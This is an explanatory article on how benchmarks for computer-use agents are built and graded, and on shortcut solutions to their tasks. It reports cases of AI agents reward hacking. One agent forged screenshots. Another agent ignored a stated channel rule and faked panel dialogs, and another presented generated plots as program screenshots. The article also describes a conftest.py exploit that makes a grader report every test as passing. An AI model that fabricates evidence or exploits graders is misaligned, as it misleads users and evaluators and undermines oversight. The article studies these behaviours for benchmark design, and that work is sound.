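# Designing evaluation environments for computer-use agents and avoiding shortcut solutions

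## How a test of a computer-use agent is built

A computer-use agent consists of an AI model and the program that runs it, and it carries out tasks by operating software. Some agents use a graphical interface, where they receive screenshots of windows, menus and buttons and respond by clicking and typing. Others use a command line, where they send commands and receive output as text. People use these agents for chores such as filling in online forms, updating customer records or copying figures from receipts into a spreadsheet.

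To measure how well an agent does such work, researchers give it a fixed set of tasks on specially prepared computers and count how many it completes. The tasks, the computers and the programs that grade the results together make up a benchmark. The count can be misleading because an agent may reach the right result by a route the designers did not intend, or produce a file that only looks like the product of the work. A grading program may also pass bad work or fail good work. How easily these problems can occur depends on how the test is built.

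*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such benchmark in enough detail to show every part of it. The benchmark has since had a major revision and a successor, and AI companies still quote scores on this family of tests when they release a model.

### The parts of a test

Every task starts with an instruction in ordinary language. OSWorld's instructions are short, averaging about 33 tokens (word fragments). Many come from forums, tutorials and video tips, and often keep the original vague wording and spelling. In one, a user has "closed the slide pannel on the left" of a presentation program and wants it back. Thirty of the original 369 tasks are impossible in the software, and the agent should declare them infeasible.

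The next part of a test is the starting state. OSWorld runs each task on a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software. Before each attempt, a setup program restores the machine to a saved snapshot, downloads the files the task needs and opens them. For some tasks it also takes further steps, such as moving a presentation to page five. Xie and colleagues wanted this because people usually ask for help in the middle of something, with a document already open. The details of the starting state can affect results a good deal. On 28 tasks that a 2024 agent handled fairly well, with 51% success, Xie and colleagues moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell in every case, to 15% in the worst one.

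The test's designers also choose what the agent observes. The most natural observation is a screenshot, by default 1920 by 1080 pixels. Another is the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the screen that operating systems and browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. Each entry describes one element, including its type (such as a button or checkbox), its state (such as whether the box is ticked) and its position. Tests on the web can also supply the document object model (DOM), the browser's own tree of the elements on a page. With these text forms, the agent doesn't have to work out from pixels where to click. In 2024 that helped some models a lot. GPT-4V completed 5.3% of OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% with the accessibility tree added, though Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing. However, the tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and some programs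 support it badly.

The permitted actions limit what an agent can do. OSWorld agents write short pieces of Python code for a library called pyautogui, which moves the mouse and presses keys. A typical action is `click(300, 540)` or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`. The agents also have three special actions, WAIT, DONE, and FAIL, the last for tasks they judge impossible. Xie and colleagues point out that agents in earlier web benchmarks could click and type but could not right-click or hold down the control key to select several items.

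The harness is the program that connects the model to the machine. It passes observations to the model, executes the actions the model returns, and stops the run when time is up. It also holds the standing prompt. In 2024, OSWorld's prompt included instructions for formatting the model's code, the three most recent observations and actions, and the computer's password for commands that need administrator rights.

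An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, which makes its own agent, lists several harnesses that use Claude Opus 4.5 with 100 steps each. Their scores range from 66.0% to 76.3%. Repeated attempts can also raise scores. The Agent S3 harness, using GPT-5, scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% with ten.

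The step budget caps the number of rounds of observation and action, and a score is hard to interpret without it. The 2024 experiments allowed 15 steps and 30 minutes, which the authors considered enough for most tasks. In later results on the revised benchmark, larger budgets raised some scores considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1%, 17.2% and 23.0% with the same budgets. More steps do not always help, though. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with 100 steps (41.4%) than with 50 (43.9%), although each figure comes from a single run.

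The last part is the checker, the script or model that decides whether the agent completed the task. In OSWorld, it is always a script that runs after the agent has stopped. The script may first prepare the machine, for instance by bringing a window to the front or saving a file. Then it retrieves data from the machine and tests it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie data for any that belong to amazon.com. For a spreadsheet task, it compares the saved file with a reference file. If the task was to draft an email without sending it, there is no finished file to check, so the script searches the open window's accessibility tree for the right addresses.

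Xie and colleagues also give the arrangement a mathematical form, a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The computer is in a state *s*, which includes everything on its disk and in its memory. The agent gets an observation *o* that reveals only part of *s*. It chooses an action *a*, and a transition function T(*s*, *a*) yields the next state. A reward function

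r : S × A × G → [0, 1]

takes a state, an action and a goal (here the instruction) and returns a number between 0 and 1. OSWorld awards it only at the final step. The agent gets 1 if the result meets the task's requirements, or a fraction if it meets some of them. It also gets credit for correctly declaring an infeasible task infeasible. Everything else earns 0.

Outcome-only grading gives the same reward to any two runs that finish with the same action in the same state, whatever happened on the way. This is useful because most things on a computer can be done in several legitimate ways, and a grader that accepted only one of them would fail a lot of good work. But it also means that the grader doesn't check the method. Trajectory-aware grading checks both the result and the trajectory, which is the full record of what an agent saw, reasoned and did during one attempt.

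### One task from start to finish

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, illustrates the OSWorld benchmark with the task "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent starts on a computer running Ubuntu Linux, with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint.

A configuration file sets the machine to its starting state. Every OSWorld task has one, and they share a layout, which Xie and colleagues show with a bookkeeping example. The first block lists the files to download into the virtual machine and the file to open. The bookkeeping task needs a spreadsheet and some pictures of receipts, while the slide task needs only a presentation. The evaluator block then specifies what to do once the agent has finished, which file to collect from the machine, which reference file to collect from online storage, and which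 function to use to compare them.

The agent now receives the instruction and its first observation. In a screenshot of Impress the current slide fills the middle of the window, with a column of small slide previews to its left. The agent does not know how many slides the file has unless the previews or the status bar happen to show it. A sensible run might go like this:

1. Scroll down the column of previews until the last slide appears.
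2. Click the second-to-last preview.
3. Hold down the shift key and click the last one, so that both are selected.
4. Open the Slide menu and choose the command that duplicates slides.
5. Check in the new screenshot that two more previews have appeared.
6. Press Ctrl+S to save, and answer the question about file formats that LibreOffice may ask.
7. Return DONE.

Each line takes at least one step, unless the agent puts several commands into one piece of code, which OSWorld allows. The median OSWorld task takes six elementary actions, according to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, so seven is close to normal. One task, marking a pile of multiple-choice exams, takes 104.

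Things can go wrong at any of these points. If the click in step 2 lands a few pixels off, it may select the wrong slide. If the agent doesn't save, the screen looks right but the file on the disk is unchanged. Partly for this reason, OSWorld has a clean-up stage that can save a file before the script collects it.

The checker then runs. For office documents, OSWorld's scripts mainly examine the final file. They open a presentation with a Python library that lists its slides and their contents, and either compare it with a reference file or check particular properties. For this task, a correct file contains the original slides plus copies of the last two. The instruction leaves their order open. If the last slides are A and B, the copies could follow as a pair (A, B, A, B) or each could sit beside its original (A, A, B, B). A person would probably accept either order, but a script that compares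 the file with a single reference accepts only one.

The script also cannot detect how the slides were added. An agent could open a terminal and write a few lines of Python that copy the slides inside the file, without ever using the column of previews. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld does not penalise an agent for reaching the target state through unexpected or unintended actions. This is fine if the score is only meant to show whether the user gets two more slides, but such a run gives little evidence of the agent's skill with menus and mouse.

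### What the agent can touch and what the checker can read

Benchmarks for computer-use agents fall into a few settings. The differences that matter most for grading are what the agent can access and what evidence the checker uses.

| Setting | Example | What the agent can touch | What the checker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Terminal-Bench | Files and programs, through text commands | Files, program output, the state of the system |
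| Web | WebArena | Pages in a browser | The agent's answer, the page, data on the site |
| Desktop | OSWorld, Windows Agent Arena | Anything on the screen, by mouse and keyboard | Saved files, application settings, browser data, the accessibility tree |
| Mobile | AndroidWorld | A phone's screen and apps | The phone's settings, files and app data |
| Hybrid | OSWorld agents with added coding tools | The screen, and also files and programs through code | The same as on the desktop |

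A terminal test is the simplest of these to grade. The agent has no screen to interpret, and its work leaves files and running programs that another program can examine directly. The agent is meant to use the terminal, so solving the task with a clever script is not a shortcut. The risk is that an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to reach files used for grading.

Web tests confine the agent to a browser and use few kinds of checks. Xie and colleagues count five checking functions in WebArena for 812 tasks, which its designers made from 241 templates. OSWorld has 134 such functions for fewer than half as many tasks, because desktop programs all store their work differently. To grade tasks in the code editor VS Code, the OSWorld team wrote an extension and installed it in the virtual machine. For the media player VLC, the grading scripts can query its web interface. For the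 email program Thunderbird, the scripts read files in the user's profile and decrypt the stored account details. Somebody had to write and test separate software for each of these methods, and any of it can contain mistakes.

Most of OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, because open-source software avoids licensing trouble. It has 43 tasks adapted for Windows and none for macOS, since Apple's terms forbid installing macOS on other makers' machines. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) built a larger Windows benchmark on OSWorld's framework, arguing that most people and businesses use Windows. macOSWorld covers Apple's system, and AndroidWorld covers phones. *Windows Agent Arena* names OSWorld and AndroidWorld as the first benchmarks to test agents in a real operating system.

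Desktop and hybrid settings overlap. A hybrid setting explicitly gives the agent both the screen and the command line, and the official OSWorld results mark the agents that have a separate tool for running code. But an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can also run commands on an Ubuntu desktop by opening the terminal program. The label "screen only" therefore describes the tools in the harness, and an agent with that label may still have typed commands instead of using menus and buttons.

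### OSWorld as it was in 2024

The original benchmark had 369 tasks on Ubuntu. Of these, 268 needed a single application, such as the Chrome browser, a LibreOffice program or the image editor GIMP. The other 101 were workflows across several programs, such as using VLC and GIMP to make an animated picture from a video clip. Eighty-four of the 369 tasks came from older benchmarks. Nine of the paper's authors, all computer science students, spent about 1,800 hours on the work: 650 on single-application tasks, 750 on workflows and 400 on double-checking. Writing the checker took about two hours per task, twice as long as preparing the starting state.

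Two authors who had not written the task then tried to complete it and reported unclear instructions, crashes and wrong verdicts. The team fixed further problems in four rounds of checks during the experiments. Later reviewers still found defects in a fair number of tasks.

The human baseline came from computer science students who had ordinary computer skills but had not used the software before. They completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. On a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, people under the same conditions needed 35 seconds and completed 88%.

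The best agent, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree without screenshots, completed 12.2% of OSWorld tasks. The best result from screenshots alone was 5.8%. Agents' scores also varied much more by type of task than people's did. With both screenshots and the accessibility tree, GPT-4o completed 42% of operating-system tasks, many of which suit the command line, and 6% of office tasks, which involve a lot of clicking in documents and spreadsheets. People completed 75% and 72%. So from the beginning, an overall OSWorld score combined at least two abilities, and the agents were much better at one of them.

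### Where scores stand in late 2026

The OSWorld team released a major revision, OSWorld-Verified, on July 28, 2025, to fix examples that users had reported as faulty. According to the *OSWorld* project page, testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some results cover 361 tasks and others 369. The team normally runs a developer's agent itself to produce a verified score, but institutions it trusts can submit their own records of the runs.

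OSWorld 2.0 followed on June 26, 2026, and is a different and much harder test. The *OSWorld2.0* paper reports that its 108 long workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. Each task has an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints, which are separately scored conditions on the task's final state, instead of a single check at the end. Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of combining these scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score, which companies mostly advertise, is the average share of checkpoints that pass per task. An agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary accuracy of zero.

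| Test | Date of score | Model or agent | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | July 25, 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 steps, coding tool |
| OSWorld-Verified | August 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 steps, no coding tool |
| OSWorld 2.0 | September 3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% (partial) | 500 steps |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% (partial) | Best reasoning setting |
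| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | September 3, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% (partial) | Official settings |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | Best reasoning setting |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September 3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | Best reasoning setting |

The OSWorld-Verified rows come from Yutori's copy of the official results as of August 7, 2026. Both scores are well above the 72.4% that people reached in 2024, but the comparison is loose because those people were tested before the 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and checkers. Still, agents went from 12% to about 90% on this family of tasks in little more than two years, and repairs to faulty tasks could not account for most of that gain.

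The OSWorld 2.0 scores need more care to compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first at 77.9%, but it combines official results with scores from other sources. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, Anthropic's system card (the technical report released with Fable 5.1) used modified tasks and grading, so the 77.9% may not be comparable with the other scores. OpenAI's own 72.6% covers only the part of the benchmark that works without internet access. The choice of tasks and settings can shift a score by a few points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, has 65.7% on the launch page and 62.7% on Yutori's list. That three-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

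Step budgets affect scores even more here than on the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3% after 150 steps, 39.8% after 300 and 49.1% after 500. GPT-5.5 already had 46.7% after 150 steps and barely improved after that, but only GPT-5.5 used a batch tool. If that tool packs several actions into one step, as its name suggests, GPT-5.5 could do more in 150 steps than Claude could.

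A model's score on Terminal-Bench can change greatly between versions. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1, according to results R&D World (2026) collected in June 2026, but 44.5% on version 4.0 in OpenAI's September comparison. Version 3.0 is apparently harder than version 4.0. Claude Opus 5 resolved 43.5% of the tasks in version 3.0 in the summer of 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and 52.6% of those in version 4.0.

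Even within one version of a test, a score may reflect something other than the model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, yet Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, almost four points more than Fable 5. R&D World notes that the only difference between them is that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over from Fable 5 when a safety filter fires mid-task.

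All these scores predate the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says is better at computer use (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

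## What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a way to pass a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. In OSWorld, an agent that duplicates two slides with a few lines of Python gets the same score as one that uses the slide menu. Whether the Python route is a shortcut depends on which ability the test is meant to measure, and people disagree about that for desktop tests. There is much less disagreement when an agent forges its results or tricks the grader, because it has not done the work.

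### Three kinds of shortcut

An interface bypass reaches the right result through a channel other than the one the test is meant to exercise. In one OSWorld task that Epoch AI discusses, a spreadsheet is open and the user wants every blank cell in a range filled with the value above it. An agent can produce a correct spreadsheet either by clicking and typing in LibreOffice Calc or by finding the file on the disk and filling the cells with a short Python script.

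Fabricated evidence is a file, number or screenshot made to look like the product of work the agent did not do. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from its benchmark of 114 tasks that require both the screen and the command line. GPT-5.5 had to build a dashboard with panels for processor use, memory and response time, and supply a screenshot of each. For the memory and response-time screenshots, it cropped the processor screenshot and pasted new labels on it.

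A checker exploit uses a weakness in the grading system to pass without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software projects. The grader applies the agent's changes and then runs the project's tests with PyTest, a tool that automatically loads any file named `conftest.py`. Before running the tests, the grader restores the original test files, but it leaves any new files the agent added. A nine-line `conftest.py` can therefore change every reported test result to a pass even though the fault remains.

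Copied answers are harder to classify. Epoch AI notes that an agent with internet access could find OSWorld's public files and download the finished document, though it knows of no case of this happening. Copying would leave a correct file on the disk, as an interface bypass does, but it is better classed as a checker exploit because the agent would have taken the file from the grading material, which a real user's computer does not contain.

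### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Researchers had names for such behaviour long before computer-use agents existed. The names come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use "reward hacking" for an easy solution that formally maximises the designer's objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. They also apply the term to an agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score, which is close to a checker exploit.

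Amodei and colleagues argue that such failures have general causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. A robot that cleans more may normally use more bleach, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. Screenshots have the same weakness. A picture of a program's window is good evidence that a person opened the program, but poor evidence that an agent did, because the agent may be able to draw a similar picture with code.

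In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues compare this with Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game. Both solutions were unexpected, and the researchers say there is no objective way to separate welcome solutions of this kind from unwelcome ones.

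Both definitions refer to what somebody intended, but a benchmark involves the intentions of at least two people. The user in the instruction wants a corrected spreadsheet, while the benchmark's designer may want to learn whether the agent can operate Calc. If the agent corrects the spreadsheet with a script, the user is satisfied but the designer doesn't learn whether the agent can operate Calc.

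Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, such as the true reward and the proxy that the designer actually measures. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

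J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 on both measures. Cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the plan with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, this reversal cannot occur between any two sets of rooms.

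Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are very rare if policies may choose actions at random. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two reward functions weight these differently, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward is the same for every policy. Almost any imperfect checker is therefore hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour would raise its score while lowering the true reward, though an agent may never find that change.

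In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold for bad behaviour at the true reward earned by a reference policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes among ordinary drivers, but a policy that pursues speed alone can earn less true reward than those drivers.

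### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark designers two conditions for finding where a test went wrong, and turns them into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent actually succeeded.

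Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, as an example of poor task validity. Some of its airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks without checking the ticket rules. It passes 38% of all the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o does. Their example of poor outcome validity is SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, where a faulty repair can pass because the tests miss important cases.

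An interface bypass doesn't affect outcome validity. If a script fills the blank cells correctly, the checker is right to pass the result. Whether the bypass affects task validity depends on the ability being tested. The script demonstrates an ability to edit spreadsheets on a computer, but not an ability to operate Calc through its graphical interface. Fabricated evidence and exploits like the PyTest one break outcome validity because the grader passes a task the agent didn't complete.

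The checklist treats copied answers as a task-validity problem and advises designers to keep reference answers out of the agent's reach. It also recommends checking odd results in pilot runs. For instance, if agents pass only the difficult tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut. Benchmark designers still use both conditions, task validity and outcome validity. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, keeps the final test data from the working agent to protect task validity. For outcome validity, a separate agent computes the scores and another inspects each trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation.

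### The dispute over command-line solutions

Some would accept a command-line solution to a desktop task because it gives the user what they want. In one OSWorld task, the user asks for help installing a VS Code extension from a local file. The command `code --install-extension`, followed by the file's name, does this as well as the menus. Xie and colleagues also present OSWorld as a test of open-ended computer tasks, and a terminal is an ordinary part of a computer. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of broad computer use.

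Experience with strict graders supports this side. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which announced the benchmark's major revision, lists correct solutions that the task writers had not foreseen. For example, they had marked changing VS Code's background as impossible, but an agent could do it with an extension. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, say that fixed checks can reject acceptable alternatives in open-ended tasks generally. They add that checking only the outcome can reward a good-looking file produced through an invalid shortcut. So this side has to require a legitimate method as well as a good result. Li and colleagues applied roughly that standard when they re-graded OSWorld runs. Their judge accepted any path that achieved what the user wanted, but it required real evidence and failed faked results.

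The opposing side starts with how readers will interpret the score. As Epoch AI observes, "computer use" suggests clicking through a graphical interface. If an agent's score rises because it has become better at writing scripts, a reader may wrongly conclude that it has become better with menus and buttons. OSWorld's project page supports this reading by attributing the low scores of 2024 mainly to trouble locating things on the screen and knowing how to operate programs. Yet Li and colleagues found that an agent that never saw the screen did about as well on OSWorld as one that worked only from screenshots.

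Skill with the screen also matters because scripts cannot do every task. Li and colleagues give examples such as a display fault that appears only when the program draws the page, or a puzzle that the user must drag into place. Someone who needs an agent for such work learns little from a score that the agent could have earned with Python scripts.

Each side is right about its own question, but it is a mistake to measure screen use with a score that accepts any route to completing the task.

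A third answer is to make the permitted tools and interfaces part of the task. XLANG Lab did this for some OSWorld tasks by adding limits such as "using only built-in features". Li and colleagues admit a task to WeaveBench only if it requires both the screen and the command line, and they recommend grading an agent's choice of tools against the task's rules. A milder approach is to report results separately. The official OSWorld results, as Yutori reproduces them, include a separate table for models that have neither the accessibility tree nor a coding tool. However, in a run that Epoch AI examined, Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no coding tool.

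Such rules make the score easier to interpret but the instructions less natural, since people often don't care which menu an assistant uses. The rules are also tricky to write. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 took screenshots through a shell command 2.2 times as often as through the screenshot tool it had been given, and it sometimes moved the mouse by script. A ban on shell commands would exclude this behaviour, even though the agent was looking at the screen and clicking on things. A rule would work better if it stated what the agent must observe and do in the application rather than which tool it must call.

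### One document, two instructions

One WeaveBench task required the agent to reorder five sections of a document with the Navigator, a panel in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, and to supply three screenshots of the panel taken while a section was being dragged. The recorded reasoning of the agent, GPT-5.5, included a note that direct command-line access was not allowed. The agent then unpacked the document, which is a compressed archive, reordered the sections in the text file inside and repacked the archive. For the screenshots, it used a scripting tool to display three dialog boxes, which it labelled "Navigator panel". The judge gave the run a score of zero.

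Suppose first that the instruction had only asked for the sections to be reordered, and that the agent had edited the file directly and said so. Someone who cares about the result would pass this run if the document opened properly, though in another WeaveBench run LibreOffice kept showing the old text after an agent changed the file on disk. Someone who wants to measure screen use would not count the run as evidence of it, but would fault the task for not requiring the screen. Someone who treats the permitted channel as part of the task would pass the run, because the instruction doesn't restrict how the agent makes the change.

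Now suppose the instruction names the Navigator. Under the result-based view, whether the agent may edit the file instead depends on why the user named it. If the Navigator was just the method the user knew, a correctly ordered file should be enough, provided the agent mentions that it took another route. In the actual task, however, the user also wanted pictures of the panel in use, so editing the file could deliver only part of the result. A test of screen use or a test with an explicit channel rule would fail a run that edited the file, but the grader would have to inspect the trajectory to enforce either.

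Skalse and colleagues' definition shows why the purpose of the score matters. For example, a checker might award 1 if all five sections are in the right order and 0 otherwise. One agent edits the file and puts all five in order. Another uses the Navigator but leaves two sections swapped.

| Run | Checker | True reward if only the order matters | True reward if only work done in the Navigator counts |
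|---|---|---|---|
| File edited, all sections right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Navigator used, two sections swapped | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The checker ranks these two runs correctly if only the order matters, but if only work in the Navigator counts, it ranks the worse run higher and is therefore hackable.

The fake screenshots are unacceptable under any version of the instruction, because they would mislead the user about what the agent had done and give a grader false evidence of screen use. A checker exploit is also unacceptable, since the grader could report a pass while the sections were still in their old order. Li and colleagues class both the bypass and the forgeries as reward hacking, but whether the bypass is a shortcut depends on what the score is said to measure.

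Whether a file is fabricated depends on what the agent presents it as, not on how the agent made it. WeaveBench lets agents draw charts with code when the chart itself is what the user wants. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to take screenshots of three views of a telescope image in DS9, an astronomy program, but DS9 would not start. The agent drew the views with a plotting library and saved them under the filenames meant for the screenshots. The images showed the real data, but none came from DS9, and the run scored zero. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent could have left a note saying it could not take the screenshots and lost only the points for those images.

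Another Claude Opus 4.7 run shows that an agent can script part of a task and still provide honest screenshots. The agent had to correct a set of desktop settings and provide screenshots as evidence. It opened the settings editor, changed one setting there and took real screenshots as it worked. It judged that clicking through the rest would be wasteful, so it changed them from the command line. The run scored 0.92.

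## What reading the tasks shows

A researcher can look for shortcuts before running any agent by reading each task and asking how somebody could pass it. Several groups have done this for desktop and web benchmarks. Epoch AI did the most thorough reading of OSWorld, to learn what a near-perfect score would mean.

### How Epoch AI sorted OSWorld's tasks

Epoch AI reviewed a version of OSWorld from after the July 2025 revision, leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks, so 361 remained. One reviewer read every task and recorded whether a terminal alone would be enough, whether scripts could replace much of the intended screen work, and whether the task had a serious error. A second reviewer also assessed a random sample. The published shares are based on how often the two agreed. Epoch AI doesn't give the sample size or the number of disagreements, so the shares should be treated as approximate.

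| Group | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal is enough | About 15% | Force-quit a frozen LibreOffice Writer |
| Scripts can replace much of the screen work | A further 30% | Fill the blank cells in a range with the value above |
| Serious error | About 10% | List unseen films from an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI could not identify |
| Needs live data from the internet | About 10% | Find the cheapest New York hotel for next weekend |
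| Ambiguous instruction | No estimate | Align "the first textbox" on a slide |

The first two groups are separate, but a task in either of them can also have an error or an unclear instruction.

Some tasks in the terminal group do not involve a shortcut. The user with the frozen word processor asks for a way to close it "from the command line", so the task calls for typing a command. For other tasks, such as installing the VS Code extension, it is unclear whether the writer had the terminal or the menus in mind.

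In the second group, the writer did intend the agent to use the screen. In the blank-cells task, the instruction doesn't name the spreadsheet, so the agent still has to find out which one the user means, but a script can do the rest. Spreadsheet tasks are especially easy to script because Python has ready-made packages for editing them.

Most OSWorld tasks are short even when done through the graphical interface. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out by hand the shortest sequence of actions they could find for every task. According to Epoch AI's account of their analysis, most tasks take fewer than ten clicks, text entries or key presses, while about 12% take more than 20 and 5% take more than 50. Even the best of the 16 agents they examined took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. An agent with a limited number of steps therefore has a reason to write a script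 when it can, even if it has no difficulty using the mouse.

### What the shares mean for a score

Suppose an agent's success rates are *a* on the terminal tasks, *b* on the tasks where scripts can do much of the work, and *c* on everything else. Its score is then

S = 0.15*a* + 0.30*b* + 0.55*c*.

An agent that writes perfect scripts but cannot use the screen might have *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, and so score 45%. It could do slightly better by recognising the impossible tasks, which make up about 8% of the benchmark. If none of these tasks is in the first two groups, its maximum score rises to 53%.

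The 45% is a bound calculated from two people's judgements about the tasks. It could be too high, because scripts replace only "much" of the screen work in the second group, and an agent that cannot see the screen may get stuck on the rest. Agents also fail tasks within their reach. But the bound could also be too low, because the two readers may have missed ways to script the other 55%. That seems to have happened, since Li and colleagues found that an agent with no view of the screen roughly matched one that worked from screenshots.

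The formula can also be turned around. An agent with score S must have a success rate of at least

*c* ≥ (S − 0.45) / 0.55

on the remaining tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% when XLANG Lab re-ran the leading agents in July 2025. In principle, every point of that could have come from the first two groups. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% a year later could not have. Even with perfect results in both groups, it must have passed about three quarters of the other tasks, assuming that the shares have stayed about the same. So the existence of these routes casts more doubt on middling scores than on high ones. It also makes improvements hard to interpret, because an agent that rises from 50% to 60% may only have become better at Python.

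Epoch AI found some evidence that agents use these routes. In the official results, agents with a tool for running code score considerably higher than agents limited to the screen, and many of them use packages such as openpyxl, which edits spreadsheets. However, the agents with code tools may also have better models or harnesses, and Epoch AI did not count how often any agent used a script in place of the screen. Counting this requires the agents' trajectories or an experiment that removes one of the interfaces, because the tasks alone don't show which method an agent used.

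### Errors, ambiguity and changing tasks

Some tasks have serious errors, so an agent can do what the user asked and still fail. In one, the user wants the "medium price" from a table, with empty values filled in by the average. The answer key has 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the checker also requires both times to be set to noon, which isn't in the instruction.

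Other errors make a task too easy. In one task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on and asks to zoom out a little. The sheet is at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. Because some errors raise agents' scores and others lower them, a 10% error rate doesn't mean that the best possible score is 90%.

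Some instructions don't ask for an action. In one task, a user explains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com, says that clearing the cache didn't help, and asks, "What should I do?" The natural reply is advice, but an agent that only gives advice leaves the computer unchanged.

Ambiguity is more common than error, and harder to count. One task asks for a different alignment of "the first textbox" on each of three slides: right on slide 3, centred on slide 4 and left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a single group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only its top box. One of Epoch AI's authors thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed correctly that it meant the text in the top box. They noticed that people who knew more about making slides, images or code found such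 instructions unclear less often.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% of them in 2024. The share could be higher, since a person can guess correctly on an ambiguous task, as Epoch AI's second author did, and such tasks count among the 72%. The 28% limit holds only for tasks that people failed because the instructions were unclear.

Guessing what a task writer meant is a different skill from operating a program, and Epoch AI was surprised by how often the guessing seemed to be by far the hardest part of a task. The skill is still useful in an assistant, since real users also give vague instructions.

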